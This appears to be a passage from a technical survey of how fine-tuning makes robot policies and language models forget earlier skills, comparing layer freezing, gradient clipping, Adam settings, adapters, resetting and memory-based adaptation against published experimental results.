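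All these results are for the task the agent is practising, so the early drop is negative adaptation, not a loss of other skills. To examine the wider effect, Zhou and colleagues measured how far the policy had diverged from its pretrained version. The WSRL policy stayed close to the original in the states it met during practice, but in the recorded states it diverged about as much as the policies from two standard methods, and did so sooner. In one maze, the recordings covered almost every location while the practice task had a single goal, and Zhou and colleagues regard forgetting the rest as appropriate specialisation. A robot that has to leave the quarry, however, would need to avoid that kind of forgetting.

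The NetHack experiments in *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* used a far longer freeze. The pretrained policy had learned by imitation, which doesn't require a critic, the output that estimates future reward. Wołczyk and colleagues therefore trained only the critic for 500 million steps before fine-tuning, to make the early updates more stable. Plain fine-tuning still destroyed most of the policy's ability.

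Training the critic in this way improves its estimates for the states that the policy visits, but doesn't change which states the policy visits. The NetHack policy still rarely left the first level when its own training began, so it lost the skills it needed on deeper levels. Freezing the policy is sensible when the critic is new and may well have prevented a faster collapse, but it protects old skills only until the policy starts training.

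### Training only some of the weights

Permanently freezing part of the network is more promising, because it changes which solutions training can reach. Sheng, Bai and colleagues (2026) did this in *Beyond Imitation* when they fine-tuned a navigation policy that plans a robot's path from camera and depth images. After the policy had learned from a large set of demonstrations, they trained it further with GRPO in simulated homes, updating only the last 5 of the 16 layers that generate the path and the final output. These contain about 7% of the network's 174 million weights.

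They then tested the policy in 11 homes that they had not used for this fine-tuning. The ranges show variation between runs.

| Weights trained | Success in unseen homes |
|---|---|
| None | 52.0% |
| Last 2 layers and output | 57.3% ± 1.4 |
| Last 5 layers and output | 58.7% ± 1.4 |
| Whole network | 52.0% ± 6.6 |

Training the whole network brought no improvement on average, and at least one run must have ended below the starting policy. Restricted training improved success and made the runs more consistent. The difference between two layers and five is too small to interpret. Success also rose from 88.1% to 90.1% on courses of densely packed cylinders and cubes, which do not resemble homes, so the restricted policy remained useful outside homes.

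Sheng and colleagues' results are consistent with their claim that the freeze protects against catastrophic forgetting, but they measured generalisation to new homes, not retention of tasks the policy had already mastered. Fine-tuning also covered several homes, which does more to keep the policy general than a single quarry would. The full network may have needed a lower learning rate than the restricted one. The same doubt applies to Hu and colleagues' comparison of LoRA with full training.

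In a supervised study, *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) show that freezing part of a network can have drawbacks. They trained a language model with 1.5 billion weights to answer short factual questions, half about facts the model already knew and half about facts it did not. They then tested it on other facts it had known before the training. In one version they trained only the attention layers, and in another only the feed-forward layers, which process each word's information separately.

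| Weights trained | Familiar facts in training | New facts learned | Old facts outside training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention only | 94.6% | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| Feed-forward only | 99.7% | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| All | 99.0% | 94.6% | 78.0% |

Training only the attention layers prevented most of the forgetting because the model learned almost no new facts. When feed-forward layers could change, the model learned the new facts and forgot old ones just as it did under full training. With only the attention layers trained, the model still learned to answer in the required format, so an operator who wanted only the format would have lost little by freezing the other layers.

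However, forgetting doesn't depend only on how much the model learns. In a second experiment, Kaplan and colleagues taught the model 10,000 invented facts about which country a place is in. It learned all of them whether the places had realistic names or random codes, but it lost 10.3 points on old facts after learning the realistic names and 2.1 after learning the codes. The loss depended on how closely the new names resembled real ones in the model's internal representations. Freezing some weights could therefore reduce forgetting without blocking learning if it kept new and old behaviour separate, but that requires knowing which weights to freeze.

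Kaplan and colleagues used a retention loss. They saved a copy of the model after it had learned the answer format, then penalised the model when its answers later diverged from the copy's. The model learned nearly as many new facts as under standard training, and lost about 2 points on old facts instead of 15. Methods that restrict the weights themselves, including low-rank updates, a penalty on how far the weights move, and EWC, did much worse.

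Low-rank updates have a mixed record. When Hu and colleagues used them to train a large robot model by reinforcement learning, the model forgot almost nothing. In experiments by Prashant and colleagues, low-rank updates reduced forgetting moderately. When Marek and colleagues fine-tuned a 205-million-parameter language model on mathematics, low-rank updates led to less learning and more forgetting than full training. Making an update low-rank evidently doesn't ensure that it avoids changing the parts of the network that old tasks use.

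Choosing which layers to freeze is even harder for a meta-learned policy. Sheng and colleagues left the upper layers trainable because they expected the lower ones to hold general knowledge of space and movement. But in the robot arm that Wołczyk and colleagues studied, the later layers changed most during fine-tuning and never returned to their earlier state, so freezing only the early layers would not protect the most damaged part. In a policy like RL², the recurrent part carries the ability to adapt. Freezing it and training only the output might protect that ability, much as training only the value matrix did in Lee and colleagues' simplified transformer. But it would also prevent the policy from learning to interpret anything in the quarry that the recurrent part doesn't already encode.

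### Stopping early and updating less often

In Kaplan and colleagues' training curves, accuracy on old facts peaked at 93% during the first one or two passes through the data, while the model was learning the answer format. It then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the new facts. Early stopping at the peak would have preserved the old facts, but the model would have learned few of the new ones.

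Developers usually stop training when the score on the new task peaks, which doesn't protect old skills. Prashant and colleagues chose each checkpoint this way, so the 9.6 points Qwen lost under standard training were lost despite early stopping. To protect old skills, a stopping rule has to monitor those skills or something that reliably predicts them.

Reinforcement learning adds a further difficulty because forgetting can come before the useful new learning. In Montezuma's Revenge, an operator who stopped training when success in Room 7 first declined would have an agent that was worse in that room and still unable to reach it. Similarly, stopping during the temporary drop that Zhou and colleagues observed would leave the policy at its worst, even though further training would have made it better than the original.

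Fine-tuning methods also differ in how often they update. WSRL makes four critic updates and one policy update for every step the agent takes. Sheng and colleagues collected 130 episodes, made two passes through them, discarded the data and repeated the cycle eight times. They chose large batches to keep training stable. Neither group measured how its choice affected earlier skills. These experiments also provide no direct comparison of retention with and without early stopping in reinforcement learning.

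In theory, collecting four times as many episodes before each update halves the random error in the gradient, which should reduce the damage from noisy steps. But every episode still comes from the quarry, so averaging more of them gives a more accurate estimate of a gradient that doesn't account for performance on ice. If the robot eventually makes the same number of updates at the same learning rate, infrequent updates mostly postpone the forgetting. They also keep the policy fixed for longer, which gives the operator time to test each new version on old terrains before the robot uses it.

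## Experiments with gradient-norm clipping

Reinforcement-learning practitioners clip gradients mainly to keep training stable. Stability helps retention to some extent, because a policy that collapses during training loses its old skills. But stable training can still erase old skills, such as a robot's ability to walk on ice.

### Where the large gradients come from

Garg and colleagues used kurtosis, a statistic that rises when a few values lie far from the rest, to measure how prone PPO's gradients are to extreme values. At the first step on each batch, the outliers came mainly from extreme negative advantages, which occur when an action turns out much worse than the critic predicted. A robot that usually walks well and then suddenly falls could produce such an outlier. Capping negative advantages at a level tuned for each task improved performance on five of eight tasks.

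At later steps on the same batch, the policy has moved away from the one that gathered the data, and PPO's probability ratios become a second source of outliers. Suppose both policies draw a motor command from normal distributions with the same mean, and the new policy's standard deviation $s_{\text{new}}$ is larger than the old one's. The ratio then has a heavy tail with index

$$k = \frac{s_{\text{new}}^2}{s_{\text{new}}^2 - s_{\text{old}}^2}$$

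A lower index k means more extreme values, and the variance becomes infinite when k is 2 or less, which happens once the new standard deviation reaches about 1.41 times the old one. A few actions can then dominate the average gradient, and clipping limits their effect.

Garg and colleagues removed PPO's clipping of probability ratios, critic updates and gradient norms, and raised the number of passes through each batch from 10 to 20 or 30. Training became unstable and performance fell. With the usual 10 passes, successive policies stayed close in KL divergence even without clipping, which they attribute to their small learning rate. The experiments support clipping as a way to stabilise learning, but they provide no evidence about retention because the agents learned each task from scratch.

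### Training with and without clipping

Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, came closer to testing retention in reinforcement learning. They trained small language models to imitate larger ones, using text that either the larger or the small model had written. A small model that trains on its own text learns from its own attempts, as a reinforcement-learning agent does. But the larger model gives it a target for every word, whereas the agent gets only rewards.

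The researchers measured forgetting as the average change in score on seven benchmarks unrelated to the new task. In the main experiments, scores changed by at most 1.3 percentage points at a learning rate of 0.00001 but fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points at 0.00005. With one of the two training losses, accuracy on the new tasks was 71% to 73% at both rates, so the lower rate prevented most of the forgetting with almost no loss of accuracy on those tasks.

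Removing clipping made training with the other loss unstable and worsened its results on the new task, but the learning rate still accounted for most of the forgetting. Piskorz and colleagues attribute the harm from removing clipping to Adam, which responds to a single huge gradient with one bad step and then shorter steps that are slow to correct it. If a model trains on its own text, the bad step also makes its next training examples worse. But short steps keep the weights near their starting point, so a model can learn the new task poorly without forgetting more. Clipping might therefore help a robot learn to walk in the quarry but not reduce how much it forgets about walking on ice.

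### Lowering the threshold

In the most direct test, Prashant and colleagues trained two language models on their set of facts about fictional authors, using five clipping thresholds, including their standard threshold of 1. Before training, both models answered about 53% of the questions correctly. The columns for earlier abilities show the average change in percentage points on four benchmarks.

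| Threshold | Qwen3-4B, new facts | Qwen3-4B, earlier abilities | Llama-3-8B, new facts | Llama-3-8B, earlier abilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.5% | −9.6 | 83.3% | −9.0 |
| 0.1 | 82.3% | −8.4 | 83.0% | −10.1 |
| 0.01 | 81.8% | −8.3 | 82.5% | −8.5 |
| 0.001 | 71.8% | −7.1 | 78.0% | −3.6 |
| 0.0001 | 58.5% | −4.6 | 62.8% | −0.4 |

Lowering the clipping threshold from 1 to 0.01 had little effect on either model. Qwen's loss of earlier abilities shrank only from 9.6 to 8.3 points, and Llama forgot slightly more at a threshold of 0.1 than at 1. The test of new facts had 400 questions, so each accuracy score has a sampling error of about 2 points, and the differences in accuracy over this range may be noise.

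With clipping thresholds below 0.01, Qwen learned much less and retained only modestly more. At 0.0001, it gained only 5 points on the new facts, compared with 30 at the standard threshold, and still lost 4.6 points on earlier abilities. The small fixed learning rate gave Qwen both higher accuracy and less forgetting.

Llama kept more of its earlier abilities at small clipping thresholds. At a threshold of 0.001, it made 83% of its usual gain on the new facts with 40% of the usual forgetting. Prashant and colleagues conclude that small thresholds do not help, which may be slightly too strong for this case. But stopping standard training early, at 78% accuracy, might have preserved just as much, as with the small fixed rate. Their loss-adaptive schedule did better on both measures.

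### Why the effect begins near 0.001

Adam's constant ε may explain why learning slows sharply only below a threshold of 0.01. The following estimate is a calculation, not a finding from the experiment. If a gradient of length c is spread evenly over n weights, Adam's step is this fraction of its full length:

$$\frac{c/\sqrt{n}}{c/\sqrt{n} + \epsilon}$$

For a model with 4 billion weights and the usual ε of 0.00000001, the step is 94% of its full length at a clipping threshold of 0.01, 61% at 0.001 and 14% at 0.0001. This fits the range of thresholds where Qwen's learning slowed.

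The estimate depends on the ε setting of AdamW, the optimiser Prashant and colleagues used. They do not report its value, so the default is an assumption. Real gradients vary in size across weights, and the weights with the smallest gradients slow down first. The calculation also does not explain the difference between the models. Llama has twice as many weights as Qwen, so at a threshold of 0.001 its steps should shrink slightly more, to 53%, yet it learned more than Qwen.

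The same arithmetic shows what very tight clipping does to training. If it makes every gradient q times smaller, Adam's averages m and √v shrink by the same factor, and the step becomes

$$\alpha\,\frac{m/q}{\sqrt{v}/q + \epsilon} = \alpha\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v} + q\,\epsilon}$$

If clipping divides every gradient by the same factor q, Adam takes the step it would take without clipping if ε were q times larger. For example, if the gradient norm is always 1, a clipping threshold of 0.0001 has the same effect as raising ε from 0.00000001 to 0.0001 for every parameter.

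### Raising epsilon in one part of the network

*A Deafening Silence* (Han, Song and Park, 2026) raised Adam's ε to 0.0001 only in a language model's output matrix, which has a row of weights for each token (a word or piece of a word). When a model trains on Korean text, many English tokens are almost never the correct answer. Every training step makes those tokens slightly less likely, so their rows receive tiny gradients that nearly always point the same way. Adam scales these gradients up to almost full-sized steps, which damages the model's English.

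The higher ε removed 39.4% to 67.9% of the forgetting in seven models with 410 million to 12 billion weights. In most runs, the models learned Korean as well as they did with the lower ε, or slightly better. However, two of the six runs with the 410-million-weight model learned much less Korean and kept little more of their earlier ability. An eighth model, with 160 million weights, collapsed at the learning rate chosen for it, and the higher ε didn't prevent this. At a lower learning rate, the higher ε removed 73.2% of that model's forgetting.

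The effect of raising ε depended heavily on which layers it was raised in. When two models were trained on English instructions, which contain little new vocabulary, most of the forgetting came from layers other than the output matrix. Raising ε in those layers removed several times more forgetting than raising it in the output matrix, but it also reduced learning in one of the models. Han and colleagues explain that the weights in these layers hold both old abilities and new knowledge. Tight clipping has a similar effect to raising ε everywhere, which may be why it reduced Qwen's and Llama's accuracy on the new facts so much.

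The output-matrix method probably won't transfer directly to a robot. A walking policy usually produces continuous motor commands, so it has no separate row for each action. A game-playing policy may have such rows, but reinforcement learning trains them differently. The gradient makes actions the agent didn't take less likely after a good result and more likely after a bad one. These changes partly cancel, whereas the changes to an unused English token accumulate. The experiment still shows that Adam's settings can affect forgetting substantially, even though ordinary clipping barely does.

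### Removing large gradients instead of shrinking them

*Behavioral Experiments for Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting* (2021) gives one reason to expect clipping to help. In its experiments with striped patterns and handwritten digits, networks learned one task and then another. The largest entry in the first gradient on the second task correlated strongly with how much of the first task the network then forgot. But this correlation doesn't show that shrinking the gradient would prevent the forgetting. A large gradient may only indicate that the new task requires a big change in behaviour, and clipping doesn't change the gradient's direction.

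Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, tried leaving out training examples with large gradients altogether. They took language models that had learned to refuse harmful requests and fine-tuned them on 3,000 of 15,000 harmless instructions, selected either at random or by gradient norm. The table shows how often attacks got the models to comply with harmful requests.

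| Training examples | Qwen-2.5-7B | LLaMA-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1% | 3.2% |
| Largest gradients | 18.4% | 15.1% |
| Random | 12.7% | 9.8% |
| Gradients near the median | 5.8% | 4.9% |

Examples with large gradients did the most damage, but clipping was not enough to prevent it. Gradient-norm clipping scales down the combined gradient of a batch without changing its direction, so a harmful example influences that direction as much as before. Bach and colleagues conclude that the damage depends on the particular examples as well as the size of their gradients. Many of the harmful examples required short answers where the model tended to write long ones.

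Filtering may be riskier for a robot because its largest gradients may come from unexpected falls, as the PPO results suggest, and those falls may be what it most needs to learn from in the quarry. Bach and colleagues saw a mild version of this problem when they kept only the examples with the smallest gradients. Their models became safer than those trained on examples with gradients near the median, but scored 0.8 to 1.9 points lower on the new tasks.

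### Clipping in reinforcement-learning fine-tuning

The NetHack policy lost most of its skill under plain fine-tuning with a clipping threshold of 4. The Montezuma's Revenge agent became much worse in Room 7 with a threshold of 0.5. Clipping therefore did not prevent severe forgetting in either game, though the policies might have forgotten even more without it.

This result is unsurprising given the NetHack settings. The network had about 33 million weights and used Adam with an ε of 0.0000001. By the same calculation as for the language models, a gradient of length 4 averages about 0.0007 per weight, or 7,000 times ε. Clipping at 4 could soften the effect of occasional outliers, but Adam would have cancelled almost all of any steady reduction in gradient length. Halving a typical step would have required a threshold of about 0.0006.

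The experiments on Kinetix and on Coinrun, a game from the Procgen collection, also used a standard clipping threshold, 0.5. The choice of this threshold is therefore not evidence that it protects old skills.

*Weight Clipping for Deep Continual and Reinforcement Learning* (Elsayed, Lan and colleagues, 2024) tests weight clipping, which is a different technique from gradient-norm clipping. Weight clipping keeps every weight within a set range, because networks with very large weights can become hard to train further. The range doesn't depend on the pretrained weights, so a policy can stay inside it and still forget what it learned earlier.

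No published study appears to have varied the gradient-norm clipping threshold while fine-tuning a reinforcement-learning policy, meta-learned or not, and then measured how well the policy retained its earlier skills. A useful experiment would compare forgetting under several thresholds at equal performance on the new task. It would also record how often each threshold changed a gradient, because a threshold of 0.5 has almost no effect if gradient norms rarely exceed 0.5 during fine-tuning.

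The experiment should include a policy with recurrent memory, such as RL², because recurrent networks are prone to the very large gradients that clipping was designed to limit. A single unclipped step might damage the weights that control how the policy uses its memory, and therefore its ability to adapt. Clipping seems more likely to protect earlier abilities from this sudden damage than from the slow, steady changes caused by training on only one environment.

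## Robots and agents that adapt during use

To protect earlier skills, most robots and software agents that learn during use keep their original weights unchanged and store new learning elsewhere, such as in a temporary copy, a small add-on or a memory. They seldom rely on small or clipped updates. Separate storage keeps the original skills available, but the system may learn less, or use the wrong version when conditions change.

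### Returning to the saved weights

In *Learning to Adapt in Dynamic, Real-World Environments Through Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, Nagabandi, Clavera and colleagues (2018) meta-trained a dynamics model, a network that predicts a robot's next state from its current state and action. At every time step, a planner uses the model to compare many possible action sequences and choose the next action. The model and planner together act as a policy, but only the model adapts. Its learning problem is easier than that of a policy trained on rewards, because after each step the robot observes the state the model should have predicted.

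As in MAML, the robot adapts its model by taking one gradient step from the saved weights θ*, using the model's most recent prediction errors. It takes one action with the adapted weights, discards them and calculates the next set from θ* again. If every gradient has length 1 and the learning rate is 0.01, the weights are never more than 0.01 from θ*. If each update started from the previous weights instead, 10,000 steps could move them as far as 100 from θ*.

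One update on scree may still make the model worse on ice, but this damage cannot accumulate. It also disappears once the scree data leave the window of recent experience. For a window of 16 steps at ten steps per second, this takes 1.6 seconds.

Resetting discards useful learning in the same way. After a year in the quarry, the robot would still start every update from its first-day weights and learn only from the last few seconds. It would also struggle with any condition that needs more than one gradient step.

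Nagabandi and colleagues tested the method on a small, real six-legged robot. They collected about 30 minutes of random movement on each of three surfaces (carpet, styrofoam and turf). On these familiar surfaces, the adaptive model followed set paths about as well as an ordinary model with fixed weights, with average costs of 4.23 and 4.24 respectively across 12 tests.

The adaptive model did much better when the robot lost a leg, walked on new terrain or slopes, pulled a load or had errors in its position estimates. It also beat an ordinary model that took gradient steps during use, but that model had not been meta-trained, so the comparison doesn't show how much resetting contributed. A second study made that comparison in simulation.

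### Keeping several adapted copies

Nagabandi, Finn and Levine (2018), in *Deep Online Learning via Meta-Learning*, introduced MOLe, which lets a robot keep what it learns without overwriting the saved weights. It maintains several adapted copies of the meta-trained model and works out for itself which copy suits the current conditions. At every time step, it does the following:

1. It measures how well each copy predicts the latest 16 transitions between states.
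2. It combines this score with the amount of past experience assigned to each copy, which gives each copy a probability.
3. It updates every copy with one gradient step, scaled by that copy's probability.
4. It trains a candidate copy from the saved weights on other nearby data, and keeps the candidate if it is more probable than every existing copy.
5. It gives the planner the copy that best predicts the latest data.

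If $p_i$ is the probability that copy i assigns to the latest data, $n_i$ is its past experience and L is the prediction loss, steps 2 and 3 are

$$P_i \propto n_i\,p_i, \qquad \theta_i \leftarrow \theta_i - \beta P_i \nabla L(\theta_i)$$

A candidate has an $n_i$ of 1, so after 500 steps on scree it would have to make the latest data 500 times more probable than the scree copy does. Over 16 transitions, that is an average factor of only 1.47 per transition.

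When the robot moves onto ice, a new copy can take over the learning while the scree copy almost stops changing. When the robot returns to scree, the scree copy predicts better, so the planner uses it again. This protection depends on assigning data to the right copy. A copy with a constant probability of 1% still takes 1% of every step, which adds up to 100 full steps over 10,000 updates.

The researchers compared MOLe with resetting and with continuous gradient updates. All three methods started from the same meta-trained weights and used a learning rate of 0.01. In one test, all of a simulated cheetah's motors ran in reverse, although only one motor at a time had malfunctioned in training. Continuous updates worked well when the motors stayed reversed throughout the run, while resetting could not adapt far enough. When the malfunction changed during the run, continuous updates did much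 worse, and MOLe did better than either alternative.

The clearest measurement of forgetting came from a simulated six-legged crawler that walked straight, turned and sometimes had a crippled leg. Continuous updating performed within 10% of MOLe during the first 500 steps, when the crawler walked forward normally. In the last 500 steps, when the crawler walked normally again, continuous updating performed 200% lower, a figure that would make a positive score negative if taken literally. In a separate test, the crawler switched between normal and crippled legs every 500 steps. Continuous updating did worse on each return to normal walking, while MOLe improved with repetition.

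These tests returned a meta-learned model to an earlier condition after it had adapted to another, which most experiments on meta-learned policies have not done. They also held the starting weights and learning rate constant, so they give unusually direct evidence that the update schedule matters. But the model predicts motion, so the tests don't establish how much a policy like RL² would forget.

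Continuous updates did not always cause forgetting. The researchers expected a cheetah that had adapted to uphill slopes to get worse at downhill ones, but it handled both. MOLe used a single copy of the model throughout these runs, so it was almost the same as continuous updating. One explanation is that meta-training found initial weights that needed similar changes for both slopes. If so, the robot needs separate copies only when its conditions require conflicting changes.

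### Fine-tuning a grasping arm

In *Never Stop Learning*, Julian, Swanson and colleagues made lasting changes to a policy on a real robot arm. The policy had learned from about 608,000 grasp attempts, using ordinary reinforcement learning instead of meta-learning. It succeeded on 86% of attempts with six difficult test objects.

The researchers then changed the arm's working conditions in five ways. They put a checkerboard under the objects, added harsh lighting, replaced the objects with transparent bottles, fitted a gripper that was narrower and 1 cm longer, or moved the gripper 10 cm sideways. For each change, the existing policy attempted the new task up to 800 times. The researchers then trained it for another 500,000 steps at a quarter of the pretraining learning rate, taking half of the examples from these attempts and half from the original task.

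| Change | Before | 25 new grasps | 200 new grasps | 800 new grasps | Best of six dataset sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkerboard | 50% | 67% | 47% | 90% | 90% |
| Harsh lighting | 32% | 23% | 44% | 63% | 63% |
| Transparent bottles | 49% | 46% | 65% | 66% | 66% |
| Longer gripper | 75% | 93% | 51% | 69% | 93% |
| Offset gripper | 43% | 73% | 56% | 98% | 98% |

The best results are gains of 17 to 55 percentage points, using less than 0.2% as much data as the original training. These figures somewhat overstate the improvement, because each is the highest of six results for that change, and some tests used only about 50 attempts. In 9 of the 30 runs, the policy scored lower after fine-tuning than before. Some of these drops are small enough to be due to chance, but a fall from 75% to 51% with the longer gripper probably isn't.

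Mixing the old and new data equally also means repeating the new data very often, which can lead to overfitting. With 800 new grasps, each one appears in training about 760 times as often as an old one. With 25, the ratio is about 24,000. When Julian and colleagues trained for longer on 400 grasps with the offset gripper, success rose until about 500,000 steps, then collapsed below the original policy's level and never recovered. Neither the lower learning rate nor the old data prevented this decline.

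The evidence on retention is weaker than the evidence on new learning. Julian and colleagues report no forgetting of the original task on the real arm, but they show retest curves only for a simulation. In the simulation, a policy trained on opaque objects was fine-tuned on 75 grasps of transparent ones. It reached its original success rate on the transparent objects and kept its performance on the opaque ones throughout fine-tuning.

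They also fine-tuned the real policy on all five changes in sequence. At each later stage, it scored between 7 points lower and 8 points higher than the best policy adapted to that change alone. This suggests that earlier fine-tuning did not seriously damage its ability to learn the next change. However, the reported scores come from the condition the policy had just practised, so they don't show whether the arm could still work in harsh lighting after adapting to the offset gripper.

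The simulation experiments also included a progressive network, which freezes the old network and adds a new one that can use the old one's features. This guarantees that the old policy stays intact, but the new network never exceeded 10% success with only 75 grasps. Plain fine-tuning learned the task from the same data, so fully protecting the old policy can make a new task harder to learn when new experience is scarce.

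### A separate adapter for each task

In *Efficient Continual Adaptation of Pretrained Robotic Policy with Online Meta-Learned Adapters*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) kept a robot policy's weights fixed and added a separate adapter, a low-rank correction to those weights, for each new task. The policy has 16.5 million weights and each adapter has 0.23 million, so about 72 adapters take up as much space as one full copy of the policy.

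An ordinary adapter learns each task without help from earlier tasks. Zhu and colleagues used data from earlier tasks to meta-train the adapter's starting weights, much as in MAML, and then trained those weights on the new task. Both stages used recorded demonstrations instead of rewards.

Across 15 simulated tasks with 20 demonstrations each, the meta-learned adapters averaged 71% success and ordinary adapters averaged 60%. On a real arm that had to put five new objects into a bowl, the meta-learned adapters succeeded in 42 of 50 attempts and the ordinary ones in 30 of 50. In simulation, the advantage shrank but did not disappear when the earlier tasks were less like the new ones.

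Neither kind of adapter caused any forgetting, because removing an adapter restores the original policy exactly and training one for a new task does not change the others. The experiment therefore measures how well adapters learn. Avoiding forgetting still depends on loading the right adapter. These robots received a written instruction that identified the task, but a walking robot that steps unexpectedly onto ice would need another way to choose an adapter, such as the prediction test in MOLe.

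For comparison, the same study trained one shared policy on all the tasks in turn, using half old and half new data. After the final task, success on earlier tasks had fallen by an average of 44 to 58 percentage points, depending on the set of tasks, so replaying old data in equal proportion evidently does not guarantee retention. Julian and colleagues used the same proportions and saw no forgetting in simulation, but their policy kept practising one kind of skill, grasping, while the shared policy had to retain up to nine earlier tasks. The shared policy also learned by imitation instead of reinforcement learning.

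### Memory that changes while the policy stays fixed

METTA, the October 2026 system with fast and slow weights, goes further than adapters in separating temporary from lasting learning. Najar and colleagues fix even the weights that determine how its memory learns. At each step, the memory network takes a gradient step to reduce

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert f_{\mathcal{M}}(k_t)-v_t\rVert^2$$

where $k_t$ and $v_t$ are two learned encodings of recent experience and $\mathcal{M}$ contains the fast weights. The memory therefore learns to associate the two encodings and needs no reward to do so, though rewards are part of the experience it receives.

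METTA resets its fast weights with every episode but keeps a short summary of each completed episode, so the agent can still use what it discovered earlier in the same task. This avoids the main weakness of resetting a model at every step, but the summaries also disappear when the agent starts a new task.

Both kinds of memory helped in simulation, but how much each helped depended on the task. When an arm had to push an object to a hidden goal, switching off the fast updates sharply reduced success in the first episode, and success was still lower with the summaries alone after 25 episodes. On a set of robot-arm tasks with visible goals, switching off the fast updates made little difference, but removing the summaries reduced success on unfamiliar tasks.

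Najar and colleagues measured adaptation within a task that did not change. They did not return the agent to earlier tasks, and they left changing environments to future work. Retesting the agent on earlier tasks could show whether it recovers from a misleading memory when conditions change without a reset, but it would not show damage to the slow weights, because these never change.

### Language-model agents with both kinds of learning

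Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, compared adapting agents through their context, their weights, or both. Their November 2026 experiments used Qwen3.5-9B, a language model with 9 billion weights, on 109 tasks in four software environments. The agents fixed bugs in a programming library, operated simulated apps, measured temperatures in a text-based laboratory and corrected database queries.

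An agent's score on each task came from its first 16 attempts, before it could learn from them and try again. Adaptation through context placed records of earlier attempts in the prompt. Adaptation through weights used GRPO or SDPO to train an adapter while the original model stayed fixed. SDPO trains the model to imitate the predictions it makes when it can also see a successful attempt or feedback. The table shows average success, using the context method that worked best without weight updates.

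| Weight updates | No earlier attempts in context | Earlier successful attempts in context |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.8% | 49.4% |
| GRPO | 37.0% | 51.6% |
| SDPO | 27.1% | 48.2% |

Context brought the larger gain. Adding GRPO raised average success by 1.1 to 6.3 percentage points under all four context methods that Mirtaheri and colleagues tested. The 2.2-point gain in the table is small compared with the standard errors of 1.0 and 1.3. SDPO alone slightly reduced average success, and on the simulated apps success fell from 57.7% to 44.8%.

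Although their weights were fixed, agents with context increasingly submitted a correction without first running a query to check it as they gained experience of the database. In the last task of one run, the unadapted model ran a query in all 16 attempts and the agent with context in none. The agent had not forgotten how to query, since its weights had not changed, but its memory led it to skip a step that some tasks still needed. Adding GRPO largely restored the habit of checking later in training.

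The main scores measure success on new tasks in the same environment, not retention of general ability. In an additional test, the researchers tried each final agent from one run in the other three environments. Compared with the original model, agents using memories from any other environment were better at fixing bugs but less successful with the simulated apps. The adapters alone had mixed effects. This is close to a retention test because it measures how specialising in one environment affects performance in the others, but it used only one adapted agent for each method and environment.

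The researchers also removed either the memory or the adapter and retested each agent on tasks it had already practised. Agents with both always did better than agents with only one. On the simulated apps, the adapter without its memory did worse than the original model. GRPO had trained the adapter with earlier attempts in the context, so the adapter may have come to depend on them. A fine-tuned RL² policy might similarly do well with a full memory of the quarry but badly after that memory is reset.

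### What a working system can show

These studies leave the original weights unchanged in every case except the grasping arm:

| System | Kept fixed | Changed during use | Where tested | Earlier conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resetting model | Saved weights | Temporary copy | Simulation and real robot | Tested on familiar surfaces |
| MOLe | Saved weights | Several lasting copies | Simulation | Retested within a run |
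| Grasping arm | No weights | Whole policy | Simulation and real arm | Retest curves for simulation only |
| Meta-learned adapters | Pretrained policy | One adapter per task | Simulation and real arm | Protected by design |
| METTA | Slow weights | Fast weights and summaries | Simulation | Not retested |
| Language-model agents | Original model | Context, adapter or both | Software environments | Practised tasks and other environments, one run |

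None of these studies isolates the effect of a lower learning rate or gradient-norm clipping on retention. MOLe and its alternatives all used the same learning rate. Every agent that Mirtaheri and colleagues trained with weight updates used a rate of 0.00001 and a clipping threshold of 1, so differences between those agents must have other causes. METTA learns the rate for its memory updates during meta-training, but this rate doesn't affect the slow weights during use.

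In the grasping experiments, the policy kept its old skill in simulation after training on a closely related task with old data included. The old data, the similarity between the tasks, or a low learning rate could explain this result. To separate the effects, researchers would have to train with and without old data at several learning rates, then compare forgetting at equal success on the new task. The real-arm experiments used only one learning rate and one mixture of old and new data, so their success supports the method as a whole but not any single part of it.

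Tests on real hardware include wear, noise and failures that a simulator may leave out, but fewer of them can be run. If an arm succeeds on 86% of attempts, comparing 50 attempts before fine-tuning with 50 after measures the change in success rate with a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so the test could easily miss a 10-point loss. Detecting a 5-point loss reliably would take roughly 860 attempts each time, which is more than the largest set of new grasps used to train the arm.
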